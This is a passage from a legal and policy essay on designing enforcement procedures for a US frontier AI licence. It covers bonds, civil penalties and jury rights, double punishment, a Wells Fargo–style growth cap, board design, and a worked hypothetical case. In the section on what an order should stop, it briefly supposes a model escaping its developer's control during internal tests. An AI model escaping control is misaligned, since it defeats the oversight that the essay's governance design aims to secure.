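The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Bell. Fault mattered a great deal under Georgia's own law, despite the state's claim to care only about security, because the state would lift a suspension if a court found the driver not liable. Georgia therefore had to consider, before suspending Bell's licence, whether there was a "reasonable possibility" that a court would order him to pay the amount claimed, though it didn't need to hold a full trial. The Court added that Georgia could lawfully have required every driver to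 have insurance or post security.

A rule requiring every frontier developer to keep a $100 million bond would fit that last description. If a developer let its bond expire, the regulator could suspend it after a short hearing on whether the bond existed, since fault would not be in question. But if the regulator demanded an extra $50 million from one developer because of an alleged breach, it would be in much the same position as Georgia and would first have to consider whether the developer had probably committed the breach.

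A demand to top up a bond could fall under either rule. Suppose the regulator draws $4 million over the contractor's account and gives the developer 30 days to restore the bond to $100 million. The regulator will say that every developer has to keep a full bond. The developer will reply that its bond is short only because an inspector misread the logs. The developer has the better argument if nobody has yet heard its side, because the disputed breach is the only reason for the shortfall.

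Most developers could avoid suspension by topping up the bond under protest. At the 8% financing cost assumed earlier, an extra $4 million costs about $320,000 a year, far less than a suspension would. But Bell may not have had $5,000, and a small developer might not be able to find $4 million in 30 days. Suspending it would punish it for a shortage of cash as much as for the breach. A large developer's failure to pay would be more worrying, because it would suggest that the company was either close to bankruptcy or defying the regulator.

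### Linkage and the right to a jury

Suspending a developer for an unpaid fine raises a further problem if Congress copies the FCC's procedure. That procedure is lawful because the agency's order doesn't bind anyone until the government wins in a court where the company can have a jury. Forbidding a developer to train a model while it has an unpaid penalty would probably make the procedure unconstitutional, even if Congress changed nothing else.

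The Congressional Research Service advises that if Congress copies the FCC's scheme, it could ensure that nobody is penalised for not paying before a court decides, and that the agency can't use the unpaid order in other matters. Suspending a developer's licence for not paying would break both conditions. If the suspension cost the developer $20 million a day, it would cost more than a $100 million fine after five days. The Justice Department could wait five years before suing to collect the fine, so no developer would hold out for its jury trial.

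The government might answer that the Seventh Amendment doesn't give companies a jury in licensing disputes, and that the Supreme Court has already rejected the carriers' complaint about pressure to pay. But the Court rejected it mainly because the orders had no legal effect except to let the government sue, so the right to a jury had not yet arisen. An order that shut a company down until it paid would have a very large effect. No court has decided this question, but the developer would have a much stronger case than the government.

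Congress could safely let the regulator suspend a developer that ignored a court judgment, since a jury would by then have been available. The regulator could also seek to revoke a licence over the breach behind an unpaid order, if it proved the facts again at a hearing where the developer could contest them. It couldn't suspend the licence just because a $1 million fine was unpaid, since the developer would then lose its right to operate without the regulator first having to prove anything at a hearing.

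An agency could still abuse that power to get around the jury by opening revocation proceedings over a minor breach and offering to drop them once the developer paid. The developer would then feel the same pressure as under an automatic suspension. A court would have more reason to suspect such abuse if the agency had never before tried to revoke a licence for that kind of breach. Even without such threats, companies must consider what else might follow from an order. Michael Pryor, a lawyer quoted by Broadband Breakfast, says that carriers thinking of withholding payment will have to consider both the uncertainty of a later lawsuit and the "possible adverse consequences" of the findings in the order.

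### Forfeiture as evidence

The mildest form of linkage lets the regulator consider a past forfeiture when deciding whether a company is fit to hold a licence, without requiring any particular result. Mining regulators already ask applicants about bonds forfeited in the previous five years. This approach avoids most of the problems of an automatic rule because the developer gets a separate hearing about its licence.

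The weight given to the forfeiture should depend on how it came about. If the developer contested the forfeiture at a full hearing and lost, it has little reason to object when the regulator later relies on the same facts. If it paid a small charge without contesting it, the payment shows only that paying cost less than a dispute. If it refused to pay a non-binding order, the order should carry no weight, and the regulator should have to prove the breach from the beginning.

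Counting forfeitures alone would be misleading. A developer with many models might file 100 reports a year and send three late, while a smaller one files ten and sends two late. The larger developer has more forfeitures but misses only 3% of its deadlines, compared with 20% for the smaller one. The regulator would also want to know whether the breaches had the same cause and whether the developer fixed the problem after the first one.

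### Two sanctions for one breach

A developer fined by a regulator may object that losing its licence for the same conduct would punish it twice. In the United States, this objection is unlikely to succeed under the Fifth Amendment's Double Jeopardy Clause, which bars the government from punishing someone twice for the same offence.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Hudson v. United States* (1997) arose from loans made by two small-town banks in Oklahoma. John Hudson, the banks' controlling shareholder, and two other directors had allegedly arranged the loans in other people's names for Hudson's benefit. The banks lost almost $900,000, and both failed. The federal banking regulator proposed fines of $100,000 for Hudson and $50,000 for each of the others. Six months later, it began proceedings on the same allegations to ban all three from banking. They settled by paying between $12,500 and $16,500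 each and agreeing not to work for any bank without permission.

In 1992, prosecutors charged the three men with crimes based on the same loans, and the men argued that they had already been punished. The Supreme Court held that the clause forbids only a second criminal punishment, and that Congress had meant the fines and the ban to be civil. A court would need the "clearest proof" to treat them as criminal despite that intention. The Court noted that fines and industry bans had not historically counted as criminal punishment, and that a ban was nothing like imprisonment.

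The men challenged only their prosecution, but the Court's reasoning also covers the combination of a fine and a ban, because the Double Jeopardy Clause doesn't apply to either sanction if neither is criminal. A developer could therefore face a fine, revocation and a prosecution over one security failure. The Excessive Fines Clause would still protect it, if that clause covers corporations, and the Due Process Clause would rule out a completely irrational sanction. *Jarkesy* doesn't change this, because a civil penalty can be punitive enough to require a jury and still not count as criminal punishment under *Hudson*.

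European law is less permissive, because a fine classed as civil in national law may count as criminal under the European Court of Human Rights' *Engel* criteria, and so may the loss of a licence. In *Nilsson v. Sweden* (2005), the court treated an 18-month withdrawal of a driving licence as a criminal penalty, but rejected the driver's complaint of double punishment because the withdrawal followed closely and predictably from his conviction for drunk driving. A European regulator that wanted to use both sanctions would be safer deciding on them together than raising the licence years after the company had paid the fine.

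Britain once barred its financial regulator from both fining a firm and withdrawing its authorisation for the same breach, under section 206(2) of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 as originally enacted. Parliament appears to have repealed that restriction in 2010. At about the same time, it let the regulator suspend a firm's permission for up to a year as a punishment, which brought the two kinds of sanction closer together.

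The old rule had some appeal because it protected firms from double punishment and made the regulator decide whether it was punishing a firm or protecting the public from it. But it produced odd results for the worst offenders. If a firm had made £50 million by cheating its customers and was too dangerous to leave in business, the regulator could close it for that breach but couldn't also fine it for the same one. An AI company that sold access to stolen weights would present the same problem. The repeal shows that Parliament, after some years of experience, no longer thought strict separation worth keeping. It doesn't prove that the rule did much harm, since a regulator with evidence of several breaches could fine a firm for one and close it for another.

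### The Wells Fargo asset cap

The best-known American example of a sanction between a fine and revocation also comes from banking. To meet sales targets, employees of Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties to two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles. That equalled roughly three days of its profit, which was about $22 billion that year.

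In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises the largest US banking groups, prohibited Wells Fargo from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, until it improved its management and control of risk. The bank could keep its customers and accept new ones. But its biggest competitor, JPMorgan Chase, grew from about $2.5 trillion to more than $4 trillion in assets while Wells Fargo stayed roughly the same size. The Federal Reserve didn't lift the cap until June 2025.

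A cap of this kind avoids some of the problems of both fines and revocation. It costs a rich company more the longer the company delays and ends when the problem is fixed, so the company has a reason to hurry. Existing customers keep their service. An AI regulator could let a developer keep serving its current models but forbid any training run larger than its last one until an independent auditor had approved its security. That would suit the case of the contractor's account, because the developer would have to protect its existing weights before producing more valuable ones.

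Wells Fargo's growth cap lasted seven years. A bank could survive that because it makes most of its money from products that change slowly. A frontier developer barred from training a larger model for that long would probably lose its business well before the cap ended. Even one year might be enough, so a hearing before a growth cap would be nearly as valuable to a developer as a hearing before a suspension. Wells Fargo agreed to its cap, so no court had to decide whether the Federal Reserve could have imposed it over the bank's objections.

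Choosing what to cap would also be harder in AI than in banking. Banks already report their total assets to regulators, and an asset cap restrains most of the ways a bank can expand. AI developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, so a company could improve its models considerably without exceeding a limit on the size of its training runs. A cap can also have unwanted effects on other people. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve relaxed Wells Fargo's cap so the bank could make more emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. An AI regulator would need a similar power if, for example, hospitals urgently needed a better model from a developer under a cap.

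## Designing the procedure for a frontier AI licence

No bill before Congress contains a full procedure for punishing a licensed frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act, pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, provides for emergency orders and court-imposed penalties, but not for developer licences, bonds or licence revocation. Without such a procedure, the administration has been "fumbling toward" ever more drastic uses of state power, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026).

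A legislature could build a procedure from parts already used in other industries. It would first have to choose whether fines and bond forfeiture should be decided in the same case as licence revocation, decided separately, or left to the courts along with revocation.

### Three designs

In a single proceeding, the agency brings one case over a breach, and the same people decide the fine, the bond and the licence. Witnesses testify once, and the decision-makers can balance the sanctions, for example by imposing a larger fine and letting the company stay open. In the United States, the right to a jury makes this difficult. If the agency decided the fine itself, it would risk having the fine overturned, as the SEC's was in *Jarkesy*. If the whole case went to court, *Beacon Theatres v. Westover* (1959) would generally require the jury to decide any facts relevant to both the fine and the licence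 before the judge decided on the licence. A licence decision that might have taken four months could then wait years for a trial.

With separate tracks, the agency draws on the bond to pay for repairs, a board outside the agency rules on the licence, and a court decides fines. Congress would also need to limit in the statute how far a result on one track counts on another, because of *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979). In that case, a shareholder had sued a company over a misleading statement. Before the suit came to trial, the SEC sued too and persuaded a judge, sitting without a jury, that the statement was misleading. The Supreme Court held that the company couldn't ask a jury in the shareholder's case to reconsider the judge's finding. An AI regulator could try to win its licence case first and then argue that the jury in the penalty case had nothing left to decide.

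Under the court-only design, the agency has to sue for every fine or restriction, except in a narrow emergency. Anthropic's policy proposals, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), describe a version of this design. In an imminent catastrophe, the law could allow provisional measures that end after a set period unless a court upholds them. The law could also limit the agency to acting on listed violations, such as a missing risk report, an evaluator with a conflict of interest, or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency couldn't then act on its own assessment of the risk, so it could have no case to bring if an evaluator was lenient. Anthropic presents these safeguards as options that lawmakers can combine with others.

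| | Single proceeding | Separate tracks | Court only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Small breaches wait for the licence question | Quick for repairs and restrictions, slow for fines | Slow except in emergencies |
| Risk of error | Full evidence in one place, but one mistake affects every sanction | Each question gets suitable proof, but two bodies may disagree | Independent judges with little technical knowledge |
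| Room for gaming | Agency can trade the licence for a payment | Developer can use one case to stall another | Developer can litigate every step |
| Political misuse | Easiest, because one agency controls everything | Harder, because officials need the board's agreement within weeks | Hardest, though officials can still decline to sue a favoured company |

Anthropic's litigation shows how unpredictable the timing of a court-only system would be. Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures 22 days after the formal letters arrived. The D.C. Circuit said it would work quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, but it ruled 170 days after refusing a stay. A regulator that waited that long to restrict a developer with badly guarded weights might be too late.

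The same litigation is also the best argument for leaving everything to the courts. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* quotes Judge Lin's finding that the ban appeared "designed to punish" the company. Anyone who expects officials to often behave like that should accept slower enforcement in return for requiring a judge's approval.

But if officials could only issue an emergency order or sue, they would be tempted to call slow dangers emergencies. A contractor's forgotten account, for example, needs attention within weeks, even if nobody expects a disaster tomorrow. Separate tracks let officials deal with such problems in that time, and Congress can still send every fine to court. On balance, this looks like the best of the three designs, provided the licence board is independent of the agency.

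Congress couldn't simply fill the board with outside experts, because under *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) only a properly appointed principal officer, normally someone the president nominates and the Senate confirms, can make a final decision that binds the executive branch. Three part-time members could meet that requirement and hire technical advisers for each case. A president might still pressure them, so developers would also need access to a court.

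### The five sanctions

The table sets out the separate-track design for a US federal licence that the government can revoke only for cause. C marks protections that the Constitution requires or probably requires. S marks protections under an existing statute, usually the Administrative Procedure Act, which Congress could expressly override. The unmarked entries, all the numbers and the exact form of each hearing are design choices.

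| | Bond draw | Civil penalty | Operating restriction | Emergency suspension | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Undone task that a contractor could do | Breach of a duty stated in advance (C) | Uncorrected breach at the stage restricted | Danger too urgent for a prior hearing (C) | Present unfitness, shown by grave or repeated breaches |
| Notice | Reasons and cost estimate (C) | Complaint filed in court (C) | Facts and proposed limits (C) | Reasons and unclassified evidence, with the order (C) | Facts or conduct behind the case (C, S) |
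| Cure period | 30 days | 15 days for late paperwork, otherwise none | 30 days | Begins when the order takes effect | 60 days, unless the breach was wilful or safety forbids it (S) |
| Hearing | Written reply before the draw (C) | Trial before payment (C) | Oral hearing before the restriction (C), except for cheap interim limits | Within 10 days after the order (C) | Trial-type hearing before revocation (C) |
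| Decider | Agency official from outside the investigation | Court, with a jury available (C) | Board | Agency head, then board | Board |
| Burden and standard of proof | Agency; preponderance | Government; preponderance | Agency; preponderance | Agency; adequate evidence until day 45, then preponderance | Agency; preponderance (S) |
| Stay | None | Nothing due before judgment (C) | If the board or a court grants one | If the board or a court grants one | Automatic for the first 180 days of court review |
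| Deadline | Decision 30 days after the reply | Suit within two years of discovery | Decision 45 days after the cure period; restriction ends after 180 days unless renewed | Board decides by day 30; order ends on day 45 unless a judge extends it | Decision 120 days after any cure period |
| Review | Board, then court (S) | Appeals court (S) | Appeals court (S) | District court (S) | Appeals court (S) |
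| Remedy for a wrongful sanction | Refund with interest | No payment, or a refund after appeal | End of the restriction and extra time on the licence | End of the order and capped compensation | Restored licence and a published correction |

Section 558(c) covers only the withdrawal, suspension, revocation or annulment of a licence, so it doesn't expressly give a developer a chance to comply before the regulator imposes an operating restriction. The developer could argue that a severe restriction amounts to a partial suspension. Writing the 30 days into the statute would avoid that dispute.

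The restriction column also allows interim limits before a hearing, but only if they place little burden on the developer. An order allowing only named employees to access the weights would be almost no burden to a careful developer, so it needs little procedure beforehand. A six-week ban on training would be a much heavier burden and therefore needs much more procedure first.

Capped compensation for mistaken suspensions is the most unusual design choice. If the board lifted a suspension after 30 days, a developer losing $20 million a day would have lost $600 million. A fund that paid up to $100 million would cover a sixth of that. Officials might hesitate to suspend a licence in a real emergency if they feared a large award, so the money should come from licence fees rather than the agency's budget.

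The statute also needs rules about what carries over from one track to another. A jury's verdict on a penalty should bind both sides in a later licence case. The board's findings should count in later licence cases but never bind a jury, which prevents the *Parklane* problem. An uncontested bond draw should prove only that nobody had done the task. A developer that reports a danger shouldn't face a penalty for what it reports unless it had already broken another duty.

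### A worked case

Suppose this law is in force in 2028 and a licensed developer misses a 1 March deadline for completing an independent audit. On 6 March the agency gives notice that it will take $3 million from the developer's bond, the estimated price of an audit, unless the developer hires an auditor within 30 days. The developer replies on 3 April that its chosen auditor withdrew over a conflict of interest and that it can't get another until the autumn. An official who didn't work on the case rejects the excuse, because other auditors were available, and draws the money on 20 April. The audit costs $2.6 million, and the agency returns $400,000.

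On 12 June the auditor reports that a contractor's account had access to the model's weights for three months. On 20 June the agency sends a notice proposing to ban any training run larger than the developer's last one until the developer secures the weights. It also immediately bars everyone except a list of named employees from accessing the weights. The developer closes the account but refuses an independent investigation, saying that the auditor misread the logs. The board hears the engineers and the contractor on 27 July. On 10 August it finds that the account did have access, though nobody has proved that anyone copied the weights, and it approves the ban. The agency sues for a civil penalty on 5 September.

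On 2 October the developer reports that an unreleased version of its current model can break into the control software that water companies use. The next day the agency suspends work on that version, except by a small team trying to fix it. The released version stays online because the report doesn't concern it. At a hearing on 12 October, the developer argues that the attack works only on outdated software. Government testers repeat the attack and find that it also works on current software. On 30 October the board keeps the order in place. The developer retrains the model, both sides test it again, and the agency lifts the order on 14 November, three days before it would have lapsed.

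| Sanction | Starts | What the developer may contest | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond draw | 20 April | Whether the audit was due, its excuse, the price | The missed deadline, which it admitted |
| Operating restriction | 10 August | What the logs show, whether a milder limit would work | The finding of access, in licence cases only |
| Emergency suspension | 3 October | The urgency, the test, the scope of the order | Test results for that version only |
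| Civil penalty | After a court judgment | All the facts and law, afresh | The verdict, in any later licence case |

None of this is enough for revocation. The developer missed one deadline, had one serious security failure and then reported a danger promptly. If the agency counted the October report against the developer, the next one to find such a capability would have a reason not to report it.

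If an inspector found on 5 December that the developer had secretly begun a training run larger than the board allowed, the agency could start revocation the next day. It wouldn't have to offer a cure period, because the breach was wilful, and the board would have to decide by 5 April 2029. The developer could dispute the size of the run and argue that it was still fit to hold a licence. It couldn't reopen whether the contractor's account had access, unless the jury had decided that point in its favour by then. Since the jury and the board use the same standard of proof, such a verdict should also let the developer ask the board to lift the restriction.

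### Testing a disputed capability

The October dispute was easy to settle because the testers could run the attack again, but many others will be harder. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, Khan (2026) points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Congress may require audits before such methods are agreed. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that the revised FRONTIER Act would add audits of recursive self-improvement. Those audits could still produce useful information, but a board shouldn't revoke a licence over a score that experts can't interpret.

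Khan also argues that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal for the Energy Department to run standardised tests, some of them classified. In a licence dispute, the department's testers would have the advantage of not working for the regulator bringing the case. They might still share the regulator's politics, and companies may doubt their competence. A legal expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that developers may end their voluntary cooperation if they believe the government's tests are inaccurate.

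A fairly accurate test can still mislead. Suppose that one in ten of the models officials worry about is dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones but also 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100 such models, it would flag nine dangerous and nine safe ones. A flagged model would have only an even chance of being dangerous, which might justify a short emergency order but wouldn't meet the preponderance standard. If a separate team repeated the test and its mistakes were independent of the first team's, a second positive result would raise the chance to 90%. If both teams used the same flawed questions, the second result would add very little.

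The board should make both sides agree on the test, and on what each result would mean, before anyone runs it. The testers should keep the exact questions secret until the test is over, then give both sides the full record.

They should also run the test on comparable models from other companies. A summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) records the claim that publicly available models could find the same vulnerabilities as Anthropic's. A comparison in June could have checked that claim within days. Anthropic's framework suggests holding models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards.

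### Auditors and trade secrets

In the example, an auditor's report started the security case, but the auditor didn't decide it. That separation matters because auditors usually depend on the companies they examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases. A favourable report would then do less to win an auditor its next contract, but random assignment works only if there are enough competent auditors.

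Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor couldn't have a financial stake in the developer, and its fee couldn't depend on the result. The government would have to revoke an independent verification organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This would discourage lenient audits, but it might also encourage organisations to recommend unnecessary precautions to protect themselves. A licence board therefore shouldn't assume that a developer broke its duties just because it rejected a recommendation.

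The agency also shouldn't rely too much on a clean audit report. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues would also give companies a structured way to correct factual errors in a report without influencing its conclusions. That might have resolved the argument about the logs in the contractor case before the agency sent a notice. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US listed companies.

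Auditors and testers need to see material that a developer would never publish. The FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict compliance auditors' notes and require them to read sensitive material on the premises. At a hearing, each side's outside lawyers and experts could work under similar conditions. Confidentiality is harder to handle in public reports, because a company can hide an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret. Khan wants developers to file an unredacted copy with the regulator and someone to rule on disputed redactions. The FRONTIER Act provides for both in independent assessments, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide whether a developer had redacted too much. Only officials could ask for that review, so a customer or journalist who suspected a cover-up would have to persuade an official to request it.

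### What an order should stop

A ban on deployment should not restrict training or internal use unless the order says otherwise. The FRONTIER Act lists development, deployment and internal use separately, so the Secretary could restrict one without the others. Its definition of deployment also excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation, so a deployment ban alone wouldn't stop independent testers from working on the model.

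The right scope for an order depends on the source of the danger. Stopping deployment deals with most of the problem if users are getting help with a weapon, but does nothing if the model escapes its developer's control during internal tests. In that case the order would need to restrict internal use too, but it should normally let a small, isolated team keep running the model, because otherwise the developer couldn't find the fault or show that it had fixed it.

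An order against a particular model version might be obsolete before the hearing, since developers update their models almost weekly, as Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Ball argues for regulating the company instead, but an order against the whole company might stop products unrelated to the danger. A better order would describe the dangerous capability, cover any version that has it, and provide a quick test to show when a new version doesn't.

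An order can't do much once the developer has published the weights. The FRONTIER Act's orders would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. Someone who had already downloaded the weights and worked alone probably wouldn't be bound. The developer could stop hosting and updating the model, but existing copies would keep working.

For such models, the regulator has to act before publication. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that released a model's weights would normally have to publish a report on the model no later than the release, so the government might learn of the danger too late. A licence could instead require 30 days' notice, with a quick hearing if the agency objected. Without such a hearing, an official's unexplained concern could delay a release for months. After publication, revoking the licence would not recall the model,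 but the agency could still seek a fine if the release broke the licence and restrict the developer's next model if the developer had proved careless.

### Winding down after revocation

When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June, customers had no transition period. Bloomberg Government reported a warning that such a blunt restriction could hurt defenders and slow software patching. Attackers using other models would not have been interrupted. An agency trying to reduce cyber risk therefore has to consider how a withdrawal would affect defenders as well as attackers.

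Large US banks have to file plans for winding themselves up if they fail, and a licence could require something similar from frontier developers. The plan would list customers that couldn't switch quickly, such as hospitals and power companies, and set out how they could retrieve their data and test a replacement. It would also list the safeguards that would stay on while the service ran down. Existing customers could have six months by default, as in banking, or less where continued service was dangerous. An emergency suspension can't allow six months, but it could exempt a few customers by name, since uses such as hospital billing are rarely the source of the danger.

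Revoking a licence ends permission to train or deploy a model but doesn't delete its weights, and a developer that has lost its income may dismiss the people guarding them. Deleting the weights would remove the risk of theft, but it would also make a successful appeal worthless, so the agency shouldn't be able to demand deletion until the appeals are over. If the government took the weights for itself, it might owe the developer compensation.

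A safer arrangement would leave the encrypted weights where they are and split the key between the developer and an independent custodian, so that neither could run the model alone. The government could test the defences by trying to break in, as Mitch and colleagues propose for high-risk developers generally. If storage, guards and tests cost $2 million a month and the appeals lasted 18 months, the custodian would need $36 million, which the developer's bond could cover. Once the revocation was final, the developer could delete the weights under supervision or sell them to another company with a licence for that type of model. The FRONTIER Act's rule that an emergency order binds successors is worth copying, so that a developer couldn't escape a ban by moving the weights to a new company.

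### Delay

The most serious practical objection to this procedure is that a rich developer can use it to keep operating. Suppose a product earns $5 million a day and lawyers can prolong a revocation case by 600 days for $30 million. The developer earns $3 billion in that time, so it has a financial reason to hire the lawyers even if it expects to lose.

Fixed deadlines reduce what a developer can earn by delaying revocation. Under the table's limits, the board would decide a wilful breach case within 120 days, and an automatic stay would last at most another 180, so the developer would earn up to $1.5 billion. If interim restrictions banned new customers and larger training runs, and this cut the product's earnings by 60%, that figure would fall to $600 million. Delay would still be profitable, but the developer would also be falling behind rivals that could train and sell freely.

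The procedure should specify what happens when someone misses a deadline. Khan notes that under OpenAI's proposal, a government evaluator would have to examine each model before release, but the developer could release it anyway if the evaluator didn't finish in time. A developer could then gain by answering questions slowly. The deadline should therefore pause while the developer owes the evaluator information, and any extension the developer requests should also extend the interim restrictions on it. If the board is late, the licence should remain in force with those restrictions, because automatic revocation would punish the developer for the board's failure. Either side should then be able to ask a court to order a decision.

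Deadlines can hurt the agency more than the developer. A company facing a four-month limit can produce a million documents in the first week and leave the agency's small staff to find the important ones. The board should be able to limit the number of documents, witnesses and pages, and to require the developer to identify the records it relies on.

In an emergency, the main protection against delay is the rule against an automatic stay. The developer can ask for a stay, but it can't keep a dangerous model running just by filing the request. But the agency's order ends on day 45 unless the agency has persuaded a judge to keep it in place. An agency with too few technical staff would lose some justified orders, so Congress would also have to fund the testers.
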